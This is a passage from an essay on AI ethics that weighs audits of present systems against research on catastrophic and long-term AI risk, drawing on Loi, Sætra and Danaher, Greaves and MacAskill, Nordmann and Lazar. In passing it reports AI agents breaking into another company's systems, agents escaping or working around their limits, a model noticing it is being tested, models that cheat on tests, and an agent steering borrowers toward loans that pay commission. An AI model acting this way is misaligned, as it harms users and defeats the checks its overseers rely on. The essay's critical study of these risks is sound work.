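Even a well-enforced audit needs a defined use, identifiable people to consult, observable harm, and a chance to correct mistakes. An audit of the loan model has all of these, at least for today's applicants. General systems and harms to future people make each condition harder to meet, though in different ways.

Large language models have open-ended uses, so ORCAA's approach is to audit them one use at a time, starting where the stakes are highest. This can work well. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot on its website, after it gave harmful diet advice. ORCAA's staff argue that an audit would have prevented the failure. They are probably right, since anyone who gave people with eating disorders their own row in the matrix would have thought about calorie advice. But Tessa had only one use. An office agent with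 40 kinds of task has 780 possible pairs of tasks, and some harms arise only when tasks are combined. For example, the agent might read a customer's e-mail about an illness and later mark down that person's loan application because of it. Separate audits of its e-mail and lending tasks could both fail to find this problem.

Consultation depends on knowing whom a system might affect. When OpenAI tested its agents in July, Hugging Face was not an obvious party to the test, and an ethical matrix for the test might well have had no row for another company. Future people pose a different difficulty, because nobody can interview them. Mepham's original matrix, which dealt with food and farming, offers a partial solution. It had rows for farm animals and wildlife, which can't answer questions either. Someone can speak for future people about interests they will almost certainly have, such as clean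 water or a say in their own government. That person has much less basis for guessing whether future people would accept some risk of catastrophe in return for cures or wealth.

Observation works for the loan model because unfair refusals are common and leave records. Rare harms are much harder to catch. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. An auditor who tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a bank that gives it 1,000 tasks a day can expect an incident about every ten days. Testers can also try to provoke bad behaviour, but as ORCAA's staff concede, this can't cover risks that nobody has imagined. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested. In a 2024 evaluation, Anthropic's Claude 3 wrote that an odd sentence might be there "to test if I was paying attention".

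O'Neil compares correcting mistakes to flying a plane. The auditor helps design a cockpit with a dial for each kind of failure and a red line at which the pilot must act. The comparison is good, and it also shows the limit of correction, because a dial is useful only if the pilot has time to respond. A bank can reverse an unfair refusal months later, but it can't compensate someone who has died or give a customer's children the house their parents never bought. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, they would have no later chance to apply what they had learned.

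These difficulties can arise with narrow AI as well as general AI. The loan model is narrow, but nobody can consult borrowers' grandchildren about it. An auditor could treat an office agent that only drafts letters much like any other office software. The method works for systems whose actions people can list, watch and undo, however broad the underlying model is.

### The case for accountability first

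AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, wants attention to stay on this kind of work. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that future individuals matter, but they object that AGI and superintelligence receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing.

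Loi and colleagues object first to treating AGI as inevitable. Once people assume that superintelligence is coming, they stop asking what kinds of AI they want and ask only how to align the kind they will get. Policy then has to adapt to a predicted outcome that it could have changed. Loi and colleagues also distrust estimates of the probability of human-level AI by 2030, because these come from polling experts about something without precedent, not from observed frequencies like those of repeated coin tosses. Finally, they think that extinction only seems to be a neutral topic. Almost everyone opposes it, so an organisation can campaign against it without taking sides on who should hold power over AI now, or whose rights should limit its use.

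A stronger argument in their favour is that people who work on present systems find out when they are wrong. New York City's law worked badly, and within about two years outsiders had counted the missing reports, the blank entries and the 17 overlooked problems. Someone with a mistaken theory of how to control superintelligence could hold it for decades without encountering any evidence that it was wrong. Loi and colleagues also hope to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives", and a regulator that has learned to get data out of an unwilling company would be useful in almost any future.

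The charge of determinism is less convincing. It fits company leaders who announce that AGI is coming, but Loi and colleagues also apply it to an article by Yudkowsky that calls for shutting down advanced AI development. Someone who thought AGI was inevitable would have no reason to call for that. A person can believe that superintelligence would be disastrous and therefore argue that nobody should build it.

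Loi and colleagues also argue that the near-term and long-term views are "structurally at odds", because a small chance of losing countless future lives will outweigh any present harm in a calculation. This is a fair objection to people who let such calculations decide everything, but it doesn't apply to someone who worries that advanced AI could kill people alive today, because that concern doesn't depend on counting future lives.

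Timing is the more serious problem for the accountability view. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Loi and colleagues quote as opponents, write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance". Accountability usually begins after a harm, and some harms leave no chance to hold anyone accountable afterward. Abstract risks can also become concrete. Ten months after AlgorithmWatch published its paper, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and California has since sued OpenAI over it. Agents that escape their restrictions are now an ordinary subject for accountability work. If AlgorithmWatch's approach had been the only one, nobody would have studied the problem until it had harmed someone.

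### Is AI the right unit for ethics?

A more radical argument for staying with practice denies that AI needs an ethics of its own. Frank and Klincewicz start with the example of mechanical ventilators, which run on electricity. A dispute about when to switch one off belongs to medical ethics, and it would be odd to call it "electricity ethics". AI might be similar. If it is wrong for police to act on predictions that someone will reoffend, it is wrong whether the predictions come from machine learning or from a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers. The problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a failure that no one seems responsible, predates AI. Frank and Klincewicz cite a rocket disaster in which programmers had reused old code.

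They conclude only that anyone who does AI ethics should first explain what AI adds, not that the field is empty. For the loan model, AI may add very little. A clerk using a paper points system that penalised southern addresses would have produced the same ratio of 0.70. The dispute over whether address is a legitimate factor belongs to the ethics of lending, and people who know about mortgages and housing will settle it better than people who know about neural networks.

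The usual reply is that AI has special features. Frank and Klincewicz report a version by Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi, who point to AI's opaque decisions, its greater freedom in making them, and its higher degree of agency compared with other technologies. The loan model is a borderline case by this standard, since it may be opaque but decides very little for itself. The office agent is a much clearer case. It also moves between lending, employment and customer service in a day, so no single profession is responsible for it. When fine-tuning on bad car advice leads a model to recommend robbing a bank, the fault lies in the model, and a specialist in the ethics of car repair would have no reason to look for it.

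Ethics work within one profession can also easily miss problems caused by shared suppliers. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits posted by an airline, a bank, a drug company and a clothing retailer. Nearly all of these audits covered tools from one supplier, HireVue. A flaw in such a tool could shut the same person out of jobs in four industries, and each employer would see only its own rejection.

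The electricity comparison supports dividing the work between AI ethics and the ethics of each practice better than it supports abolishing AI ethics. Hospitals follow medical ethics when they decide who gets a ventilator, but they also follow wiring codes, because electricity carries the same risks of shocks, fires and power cuts in hospitals, banks and homes. The bank's dispute over addresses is a question for lending ethics. An agent that looks for a way around its spending limit is more like faulty wiring, and the bank needs someone who would recognise the problem wherever such agents are used.

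## Weighing likely present harms against unlikely catastrophes

A regulator with money for one more programme might fund better audits of loan models or research on how to keep control of AI that nobody has built yet. The audits address a harm that is certainly happening, while the research addresses one that may never happen but could kill everyone. Insurers and chemical companies have long had methods for comparing likely small losses with unlikely large ones. Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that people debating AI adopt these methods.

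Sætra and Danaher wrote during a public dispute over AI risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a short statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that AI threatens humanity by worsening inequality and degrading information, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy". Sætra and Danaher point out that this dispute would look strange to a corporate risk manager, who routinely deals with both likely harms and unlikely catastrophes.

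### A matrix and four responses

Risk managers define a risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequences, and often plot risks on a chart of likelihood against impact. On their version of this chart, Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate human extinction caused by runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact. They rate bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact, and the environmental effects of data centres as likely, with a medium or low impact.

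Two principles then guide what to do. Proportionality means that the effort spent on a risk should match its level. Alignment means considering all the risks at once so that the responses fit together, and here it has nothing to do with giving AI the right goals. Sætra and Danaher imagine a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another worries that a carbon-intensive business has no future. A sensible board would prevent the spills and also start to change the business.

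The standard responses to a risk are to tolerate it, treat it, transfer it, or terminate the activity that causes it:

| Response | Biased loan model | Loss of control over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | Accept a small gap and keep measuring it | Acknowledge the warning but do nothing yet |
| Treat | Change the inputs and compensate applicants | Limit what systems may do and study how to control them |
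| Transfer | Buy insurance against claims | Possible for a company, but not for humanity |
| Terminate | Withdraw the model | Stop developing such systems |

"Tolerate" is the most useful of these for the debate over AI. Someone who thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated can agree to put it on the chart and then argue for tolerating it, a position that is easier to discuss than whether the danger should be mentioned at all.

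The likelihood-impact chart is crude. Many companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. Bias might get 5 × 2 = 10 and extinction 1 × 5 = 5, so bias would look like twice the risk. But if the top impact score covers everything from a million deaths to eight billion, that ranking reflects the scale more than the risks. Unlike an ethical matrix, the chart also can't show that biased lending mostly harms one group.

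### When the two risks are equal

Actual quantities avoid the problem with scores. Suppose that AI systems are certain to harm 100 million people, and that the harm costs each of them one hundredth of what death would. The total is equivalent to 1 million deaths. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, with probability $p$. The two expected losses are equal when

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times p = 1{,}000{,}000, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

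This is 0.0125%. If the catastrophe is likelier than that, it is the larger expected loss.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the present harm is only a thousandth as bad as death, the threshold falls to 1 in 80,000. If instead the harm affects 100 million people every year until 2100, it is equivalent to about 74 million deaths, and the threshold rises to roughly 0.9%. Auditors can count wrongful refusals, but they cannot establish how many together are as bad as one death.

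The larger risk is not always the better one to work on. If $p$ is 0.1%, the catastrophe's expected toll is 8 million deaths, eight times the one-off present harm. But suppose $1 billion would remove 10% of the present harm or only 1% of the risk of catastrophe. The money would prevent the equivalent of 100,000 deaths if spent on the present harm, but an expected 80,000 if spent on the catastrophe. The regulator should therefore start with the loan models, and might switch to the catastrophe once the easy improvements have run out.

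### A probability nobody can measure

The most elaborate attempt to estimate $p$ is probably a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The results come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). The last two columns apply them to 8 billion people and to the harm that recurs every year.

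| Estimate | Probability | Expected deaths | More than the yearly harm (74 million)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 960 million | Yes |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 240 million | Yes |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 20 million | No |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 80 million | Barely |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 30 million | No |

All five estimates are far above 1 in 8,000, so the catastrophe outweighs the one-off harm under any of them. Whether it outweighs the yearly harm depends on which of the two medians is used. The superforecasters' lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the published graph.

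Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on any of these probability estimates. Like Loi and colleagues, they object that there are no past cases to count. Astronomers have never seen a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links small ones to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and a good track record in other subjects is weak evidence of good judgment about AI.

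Track records are especially poor evidence of how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two predict different events, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better on a common scoring rule. I estimate from their example that testing both on the same events would reduce this to roughly 100,000, but nobody has a record that long either.

 

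They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Forecasts of AI's abilities, however, have been too low. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that by June 2022, less than a year after forecasters made their predictions, AI had surpassed their 90% range on two of four benchmarks. The tournament itself took place before OpenAI released GPT-4.

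A probability that nobody can measure may still be large enough to matter. A regulator who declines to estimate $p$ and spends everything on loan audits is acting as if the catastrophe were unlikely or the research useless. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that estimating the probabilities of such events can help policymakers. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the regulator still has to decide how to divide the budget.

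Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is stronger. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine, and an average of expert hunches is a poor reason. The argument is much weaker against a modest research budget, because funding research doesn't restrict anyone.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

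The comparison so far includes only the 8 billion deaths in the catastrophe itself. Extinction would also prevent all later lives, to which longtermism gives great weight. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a demanding version, in which the most important feature of people's actions today is their effect on the far future.

Greaves and MacAskill's argument starts from how many people could live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ more lives. If people settle other planets, or if conscious software is possible, there could be far more. Their main estimate of the expected number is 10²⁴. Even a small chance of an enormous population dominates the expected number, just as one billionaire can dominate the average wealth of a village.

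If preventing a life is as bad as ending one, the threshold for the one-off harm collapses:

| Lives counted | Number | Probability at which the risks are equal |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10⁹ | 1 in 8,000 |
| Future lives, restricted estimate | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 million |
| Future lives, low estimate | 10¹⁸ | 1 in a trillion |
| Future lives, main estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 in a quintillion (10¹⁸) |

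Greaves and MacAskill also ask what money can achieve. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of it. With $N$ lives at stake, each $100 then saves

$$N \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \times \frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{N}{10^{12}}$$

lives on average. On the restricted estimate that is 100 lives. Their benchmark for helping people now is bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. But if only the 8 billion people alive count, the same $100 spent on AI saves 0.008 lives, and bednets are about three times better. With the experts' median of 3% in place of 0.1%, AI spending saves 0.24 lives and wins again, without any future people. Someone can therefore reach the longtermist's priorities by way of a high probability instead of a large future.

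The argument from numbers depends on future lives counting as much as present ones. If people discount future welfare by 1% a year simply because it is later, the 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth count for only about 10 billion, roughly as many as are alive now. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount would defeat their argument, but most moral philosophers reject discounting for time alone, since being born later doesn't seem to make someone's pain matter less.

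Another objection is that no one is harmed by never being born. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not cause extinction. A dictator could use superintelligence to hold power forever, leaving billions of people with worse lives than they might have had. In a later essay published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that there may be more to gain from improving the future than from making survival more likely.

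### Long odds, ignorance and individual claims

Greaves and MacAskill consider the reliance on small probabilities one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory that always recommends such gambles "fanatical".

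Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. Imagine a series of gambles, each very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but with a far bigger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up taking a minuscule chance of an enormous prize, so avoiding that absurd gamble means refusing, at some point, a tiny drop in probability however much larger the prize becomes. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their own odds are absurd. On their figures, $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and people wear helmets against smaller risks. A $10,000 donation has only a 1 in 10 billion chance, and they concede that few everyday decisions depend on odds like that.

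The objection has little force against people who think the risk is a few percent. Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it soon, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance.

Ignorance of distant effects is a harder objection to dismiss. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to help posterity by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and would never have thought of promoting science. They reply that people can only act on the evidence they have, and that work on AI safety is at least more likely to help than to backfire. That is plausible but far from certain, since safety research could also speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell. They accept that, on sufficiently pessimistic estimates, funding bednets is the better choice even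 if there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. They consider those estimates unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

A different objection would apply even if every number were known. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, describes a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives on average. Curran thinks the philanthropist should still treat the patients, because we should compare what individuals stand to lose, and no individual suffers the combined loss. Each patient faces near-certain death, while the research lowers each citizen's risk by one in two million. The philanthropist also can't tell the patients that 50 others will live instead, because there is a 99.99995% chance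 that the research saves nobody.

Curran's principle also applies to the present harm, because no single person suffers the million deaths' worth of it. The comparison is then between one victim, who would be spared a loss worth a hundredth of a death, and one person whose risk of dying would fall. If the risk of catastrophe is 3% and the research removes 1% of that risk, the person's risk falls by 3 in 10,000. The victim's claim is then about 33 times as strong, compared with two million times in Curran's example. If the research removed a third of the risk, the two claims would be equal.

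Loi and colleagues object that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a basic right. Greaves and MacAskill largely agree where the violation is serious, and deny that their view would justify atrocities. Such rights limit the means people may use, so a bank may not discriminate against group B in order to donate the profits to AI safety. These rights are less helpful to a regulator choosing between two permissible programmes, although a state that has promised its citizens equal treatment must fund some enforcement however the total benefits compare.

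### Who decides what counts as a risk

Sætra and Danaher report that some scholars reject this way of comparing risks because they regard risk as socially constructed, and so see calling any measurement of it objective as a political act. Whoever draws up a risk chart chooses which dangers to include and whose losses count as impact. For example, Loi and colleagues argue that human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate, and the world might be unable to deal with an existential threat. They suspect that longtermists neglect this route to catastrophe because it is harder to model than a rogue AI, though they accept that the suspicion needs evidence.

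The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they think drive the race to build AGI. In the abstract on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they trace the goal of building AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety "to evade accountability". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, adds the engineering argument that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so developers should build systems with a defined scope.

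Brennan replies that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and large funders in the movement support both present and future people. Brennan thinks the dispute is really about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, while people who don't think so worry more about climate change.

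The history of an idea can explain who holds it and whom they tend to overlook. That is a good reason for a government to include other people when it draws up its chart, but the history can't show that the probability of catastrophe is low. The engineering argument is better, and someone who fears extinction could accept all of it. Brennan is right that the dispute is mostly about facts if the probability is 3%, but goes too far in leaving philosophy out. At one in a million, catastrophe is the smaller risk if only living people count and by far the larger if 10¹⁴ future people do, so the ranking depends on the philosophical question of whether to count future people.

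Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics like Gebru and Torres would ever agree on a matrix. They suggest separating the dispute over how large a particular risk is from the dispute over the political effects of discussing it as a separate, measurable thing. That would help, because a warning can be true even if a company exploits it.

### What a government can decide anyway

Shulman and Thornley object that a government that accepted the longtermist argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept. They instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use and which can be limited to the present generation.

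Shulman and Thornley start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They infer that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, some ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust figures of this kind, and the one for AI is the most speculative. But the case for spending more on prevention holds even if the estimates are inaccurate, as long as the risks exceed some fairly low value.

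Even Greaves and MacAskill's much lower figure of 0.1% illustrates this. If $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, it saves on average 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each. About 3,400 of them would be Americans, so a US government that ignored everyone else would pay roughly $300,000 per life. American regulators have generally accepted safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved. A philanthropist who can buy bednets should still do so, because they save a life for $4,000.

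A risk matrix would have shown both the government and the philanthropist AI catastrophe and biased lending together, which is useful when each camp would rather discuss only one of them. It could not have supplied the 0.1% figure or settled whether the interests of foreigners and future people should count. The guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk is the easiest of these inputs to improve, because a government can fund some of the research and see what it achieves.

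## Whether ethics can guide the design of AI that does not exist yet

Research on how to control advanced AI has to start before anyone has built it, when people know least about what they are trying to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge gave the example of cars, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. By the time cars were causing smog, cities had suburbs where it was hard to live without driving.

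Many writers quote this dilemma and stop there, as Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Collingridge also proposed a way around it by preferring decisions that are cheap to reverse. Suppose the bank can either rent its office agent by the month and keep the staff who used to do the work, or dismiss them and rebuild its systems around one supplier. Rebuilding saves an extra $10 million over five years but would cost $30 million to undo, so it is the better choice only if the chance of having to undo it is below one in three. The bank can estimate that chance from how often other large computer projects have failed, even without knowing what would go wrong.

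Collingridge also warned that forecasts can bring about what they predict. Electricity planners who expected demand to grow built more power stations, customers got used to plentiful power, and demand grew. Companies that build data centres because they expect general AI may likewise be helping to bring it about, so its arrival on schedule wouldn't show that it was inevitable.

Keeping decisions reversible is good advice for a bank, but the release of a superintelligence may be irreversible. Collingridge thought societies should avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps. Applied to superintelligence, this is an argument against building one, at least until somebody knows how to correct it. Anyone who plans to build one anyway, or expects others to, still needs some ethical guidance about its design in advance. Critics have doubted that such guidance is possible or worth the effort.

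### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, made the best-known version of this criticism about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In *If and Then* (2007), Nordmann argued that ethicists had a bad habit of starting a sentence with a remote possibility and ending it with a demand for immediate action, dropping the "if" in between. For example, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is like killing, but that doesn't make someone who doubts the research today an accomplice to murder. Nordmann thought such work "squanders the scarce and valuable resource of ethical concern".

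Nordmann was also suspicious of trend lines. A workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating reported a speed of 2 bits a minute in 2002. Four years later the speed was 40 bits, or about five letters. The draft minutes suggested that "a similar rate of progress" might bring it close to natural speech, roughly 750 letters a minute, by 2020. That depends on what "similar" means. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients would have reached about 22 letters a minute in 2020, and if it had kept multiplying by the same factor, about 180,000.

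Nordmann preferred the way people had responded to global warming. They first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann criticized Bostrom, among others, for writing that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann compared this to creationists who expect biologists to disprove them. The comparison looks weaker now, because Bostrom claimed only that people should not count on human-level AI being absent, and forecasters now argue about dates before 2030. Nordmann's criticism of some other visions of the time looks stronger, since nobody has yet achieved unlimited life extension.

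The best reply to Nordmann accepts half of the criticism and keeps claims about future technology conditional. An engineer can work out which streets would flood if a dam burst without predicting that it will. Climate policy now also includes sea walls and relocation plans, so people do prepare for a world that is partly under water. Armin Grunwald took a middle position in the nanotechnology debate, arguing that speculation has a place as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that they should call it exploratory philosophy and not applied ethics. This seems right for superintelligence, but less so for the next version of the office agent, which its developer may release within months.

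### Ng's Mars

Andrew Ng compared advanced AI with overpopulation on Mars to make a point about what anyone could usefully do about it. When he made the comparison in a 2015 interview (Splinter's *The case against killer robots*), he said the problem might be hundreds of years away because human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had processed far more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people did. He repeated the comparison at a conference the next year, where he was more worried about jobs (Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

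The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). When to start work depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If the problem arrives in year $T$ and a solution takes $L$ years, people have to start by

$$T - L$$

Russell argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also rejected Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Because AI companies are already putting huge resources into building more capable AI, Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

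The asteroid analogy answers the claim that advanced AI is too far away, but not Ng's claim that nobody could work on it productively, because engineers know what an asteroid is and roughly what it would take to deflect one. Ng's claim was reasonable in 2015, when researchers who feared advanced AI had very little to experiment on. It no longer holds, because they can now test remedies on general-purpose models that deceive, cheat on tests and become misaligned after training on bad car advice.

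### Lazar's defence of looking ahead

The philosopher Seth Lazar answers a broader set of objections in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Some are moral. To study the effects of very capable AI, an ethicist has to suppose that AI is or will soon be very capable, which can look like free advertising for the companies that sell it. Some ethicists avoid that impression by predicting disaster, but critics then accuse them of distracting from present harms and of having nothing to offer in the more likely case that AI changes society a great deal without killing anyone.

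The other objections are about knowledge. People are bad at predicting complex social events, and they often try to predict a technology's effects from its design alone, as if laws, businesses and users made no difference. Lazar's examples of this mistake include early fears that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and that AI-generated content would destroy democracy by itself. Lazar thinks much of the theory of existential risk contains the same mistake.

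Lazar's answer is that sometimes people can't afford to wait for the evidence. Looking ahead is especially worthwhile under four conditions:

- The technology is advancing quickly.
- Research findings can reach wide use soon after their discovery.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have some way to influence the outcome beforehand.

AI's rapid progress and its wide range of outcomes are hard to dispute. Lazar admits that the speed of deployment is more contentious. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people. By 2010, a new method for predicting which links people would click could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. A company can now add a new AI model to software people already use by sending out an update.

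Lazar contrasts ethicists' influence over AI with their influence over human cloning. Ethicists could advise on whether to allow cloning, but they could hardly adjust the process to suit human values. The developers of an AI agent, however, decide directly how it behaves. This difference is real, but the control belongs to developers rather than ethicists. For example, only OpenAI could add the instructions and software that made its agents less likely to break in during tests.

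To avoid bad predictions, Lazar limits most of the work to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Ethicists who imagine a purely hypothetical machine can give it any powers they like, and they have no way to influence its design. If they also imagine a different society around it, they are guessing about both the machine and the society.

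Within the horizon, Lazar's ethicist doesn't predict how things will turn out. The task is to find features of a plausible future system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the institutions it would enter. For a harm that depends on some new capability,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{capability, present institutions})$$

and Lazar's method examines the conditional probability at the end. This keeps Nordmann's "if" in place. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate can accept the whole analysis and still put the chance of the capability near zero.

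Nordmann's complaint about wasted effort is still partly right. Ethicists could study any number of imaginary capabilities, and to choose among them they need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

### An agent that finds a loan

Lazar's running example is AI agents built on language models. These agents will enter an economy dominated by platforms, the companies through which users deal with businesses. Lazar expects agents to make the platforms more powerful, but says people can resist this tendency.

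Suppose, for example, that someone asks the agent on their phone to find and take out a $10,000 loan. The agent can compare lenders, fill in the forms and accept an offer without supervision. The company that runs the agent also controls the phone's software and earns commission from some of the lenders.

A search engine in the same position can put those lenders at the top of the page, but the user can still scroll down. An agent that picks the loan need not show the alternatives. If it steers one borrower in ten towards a loan that costs half a percentage point more, each of those borrowers pays about $50 extra a year, and few will notice. With a million borrowers in total, that comes to $5 million a year. The same capability could also help borrowers, because an agent that worked only for them could check fifty lenders, including those that pay no commission.

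A designer can act on this before any such agent is on sale. The agent could keep a list of the offers it rejected, ignore commissions when it ranks loans, and let users take their records to a competitor. An auditor could send it the same requests with commissions switched on and off. In a paper with Sayash Kapoor and another co-author, Lazar has also argued for agents that serve their users instead of platforms.

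None of this requires predicting when loan-finding agents will arrive. But the example is fairly easy, because it resembles the familiar conflict of interest of a financial adviser paid on commission. It doesn't show that the method would find a hazard with no precedent.

### Did warnings about biased algorithms work?

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is, surprisingly, algorithmic discrimination, the standard example of a present harm. Lazar thinks biased algorithms have so far done less damage than someone who knew the research might have feared, and credits the researchers, who showed how bias would arise, proposed remedies and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix. Lazar's examples include facial recognition that worked less well for some groups and racist labels in Google's photo software. In each case, critics found the problem early and the company improved the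 product.

But people were already using these products. Critics found the faults by examining what the systems did, as an auditor would, and Lazar describes the timing as "ex ante (or at least early)". In these examples, people caught faults while a technology was still spreading rather than foreseeing them.

If Lazar is right about the results, though, practice-focused and anticipatory ethics are much less opposed than they seem, because an audit of one generation of systems is also anticipatory ethics for the next. For example, an auditor who publishes the finding that applicants' addresses explain most of a gap in loan approvals is helping to design future loan models.

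Lazar gives no measure of the total harm, and one would be hard to find. Most of New York City's published hiring audits had gaps in their data on race or sex, so discrimination may look modest only because nobody recorded it. Showing that the harm was less than people expected also requires a clear statement of how much they originally expected.

It needs a comparison as well. Researchers could compare products that critics had named with similar products that they hadn't. Suppose the gap in error rates between two groups fell from 30 percentage points to 10 in the named products, and from 30 to 20 in the others. The criticism would then account for

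$$(30 - 10) - (30 - 20) = 10$$

points of the improvement, if both sets of products would otherwise have improved equally. Even this could underestimate the effect, since the other companies may have read the same research. There are also less flattering explanations to rule out. Companies may have been slow to adopt the algorithms, discrimination law may have deterred the worst uses, or the algorithms may have replaced people who were just as biased.

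Lazar is also inconsistent about harms that fail to appear. AI-generated content has not destroyed democracy, which Lazar treats as a failed prediction, yet Lazar credits warnings for the fact that biased algorithms have done less damage than people feared. Perhaps both judgments are correct, but the absence of these harms could also mean that warnings about fake content made voters and platforms more careful, or that the fears about bias were exaggerated.

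### Three ways to reason about transformative AI

The loan-finding agent is a small step from present systems. Transformative AI would cause rapid, radical change in almost every sector of society, and Lazar's definition adds that its capabilities would be hard to anticipate in detail. This nearly puts it beyond the horizon by definition. Lazar nevertheless thinks it is probably within the horizon, because there is a serious chance that someone will develop it within a decade. If so, the companies that now lead the field will probably develop it from present systems, and it will probably enter a world much like this one.

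The most cautious of Lazar's three approaches is to look for problems in a company's own vision. A company that says it will build a safe superintelligence should be able to explain how citizens would keep control of it, because a machine could reliably solve everyone's problems and still leave people unable to govern themselves. This approach requires no forecast, so a regulator could use it now. It should also satisfy Nordmann, who wanted ethicists to stop asking what the future will bring and ask why people should accept a particular promise about it.

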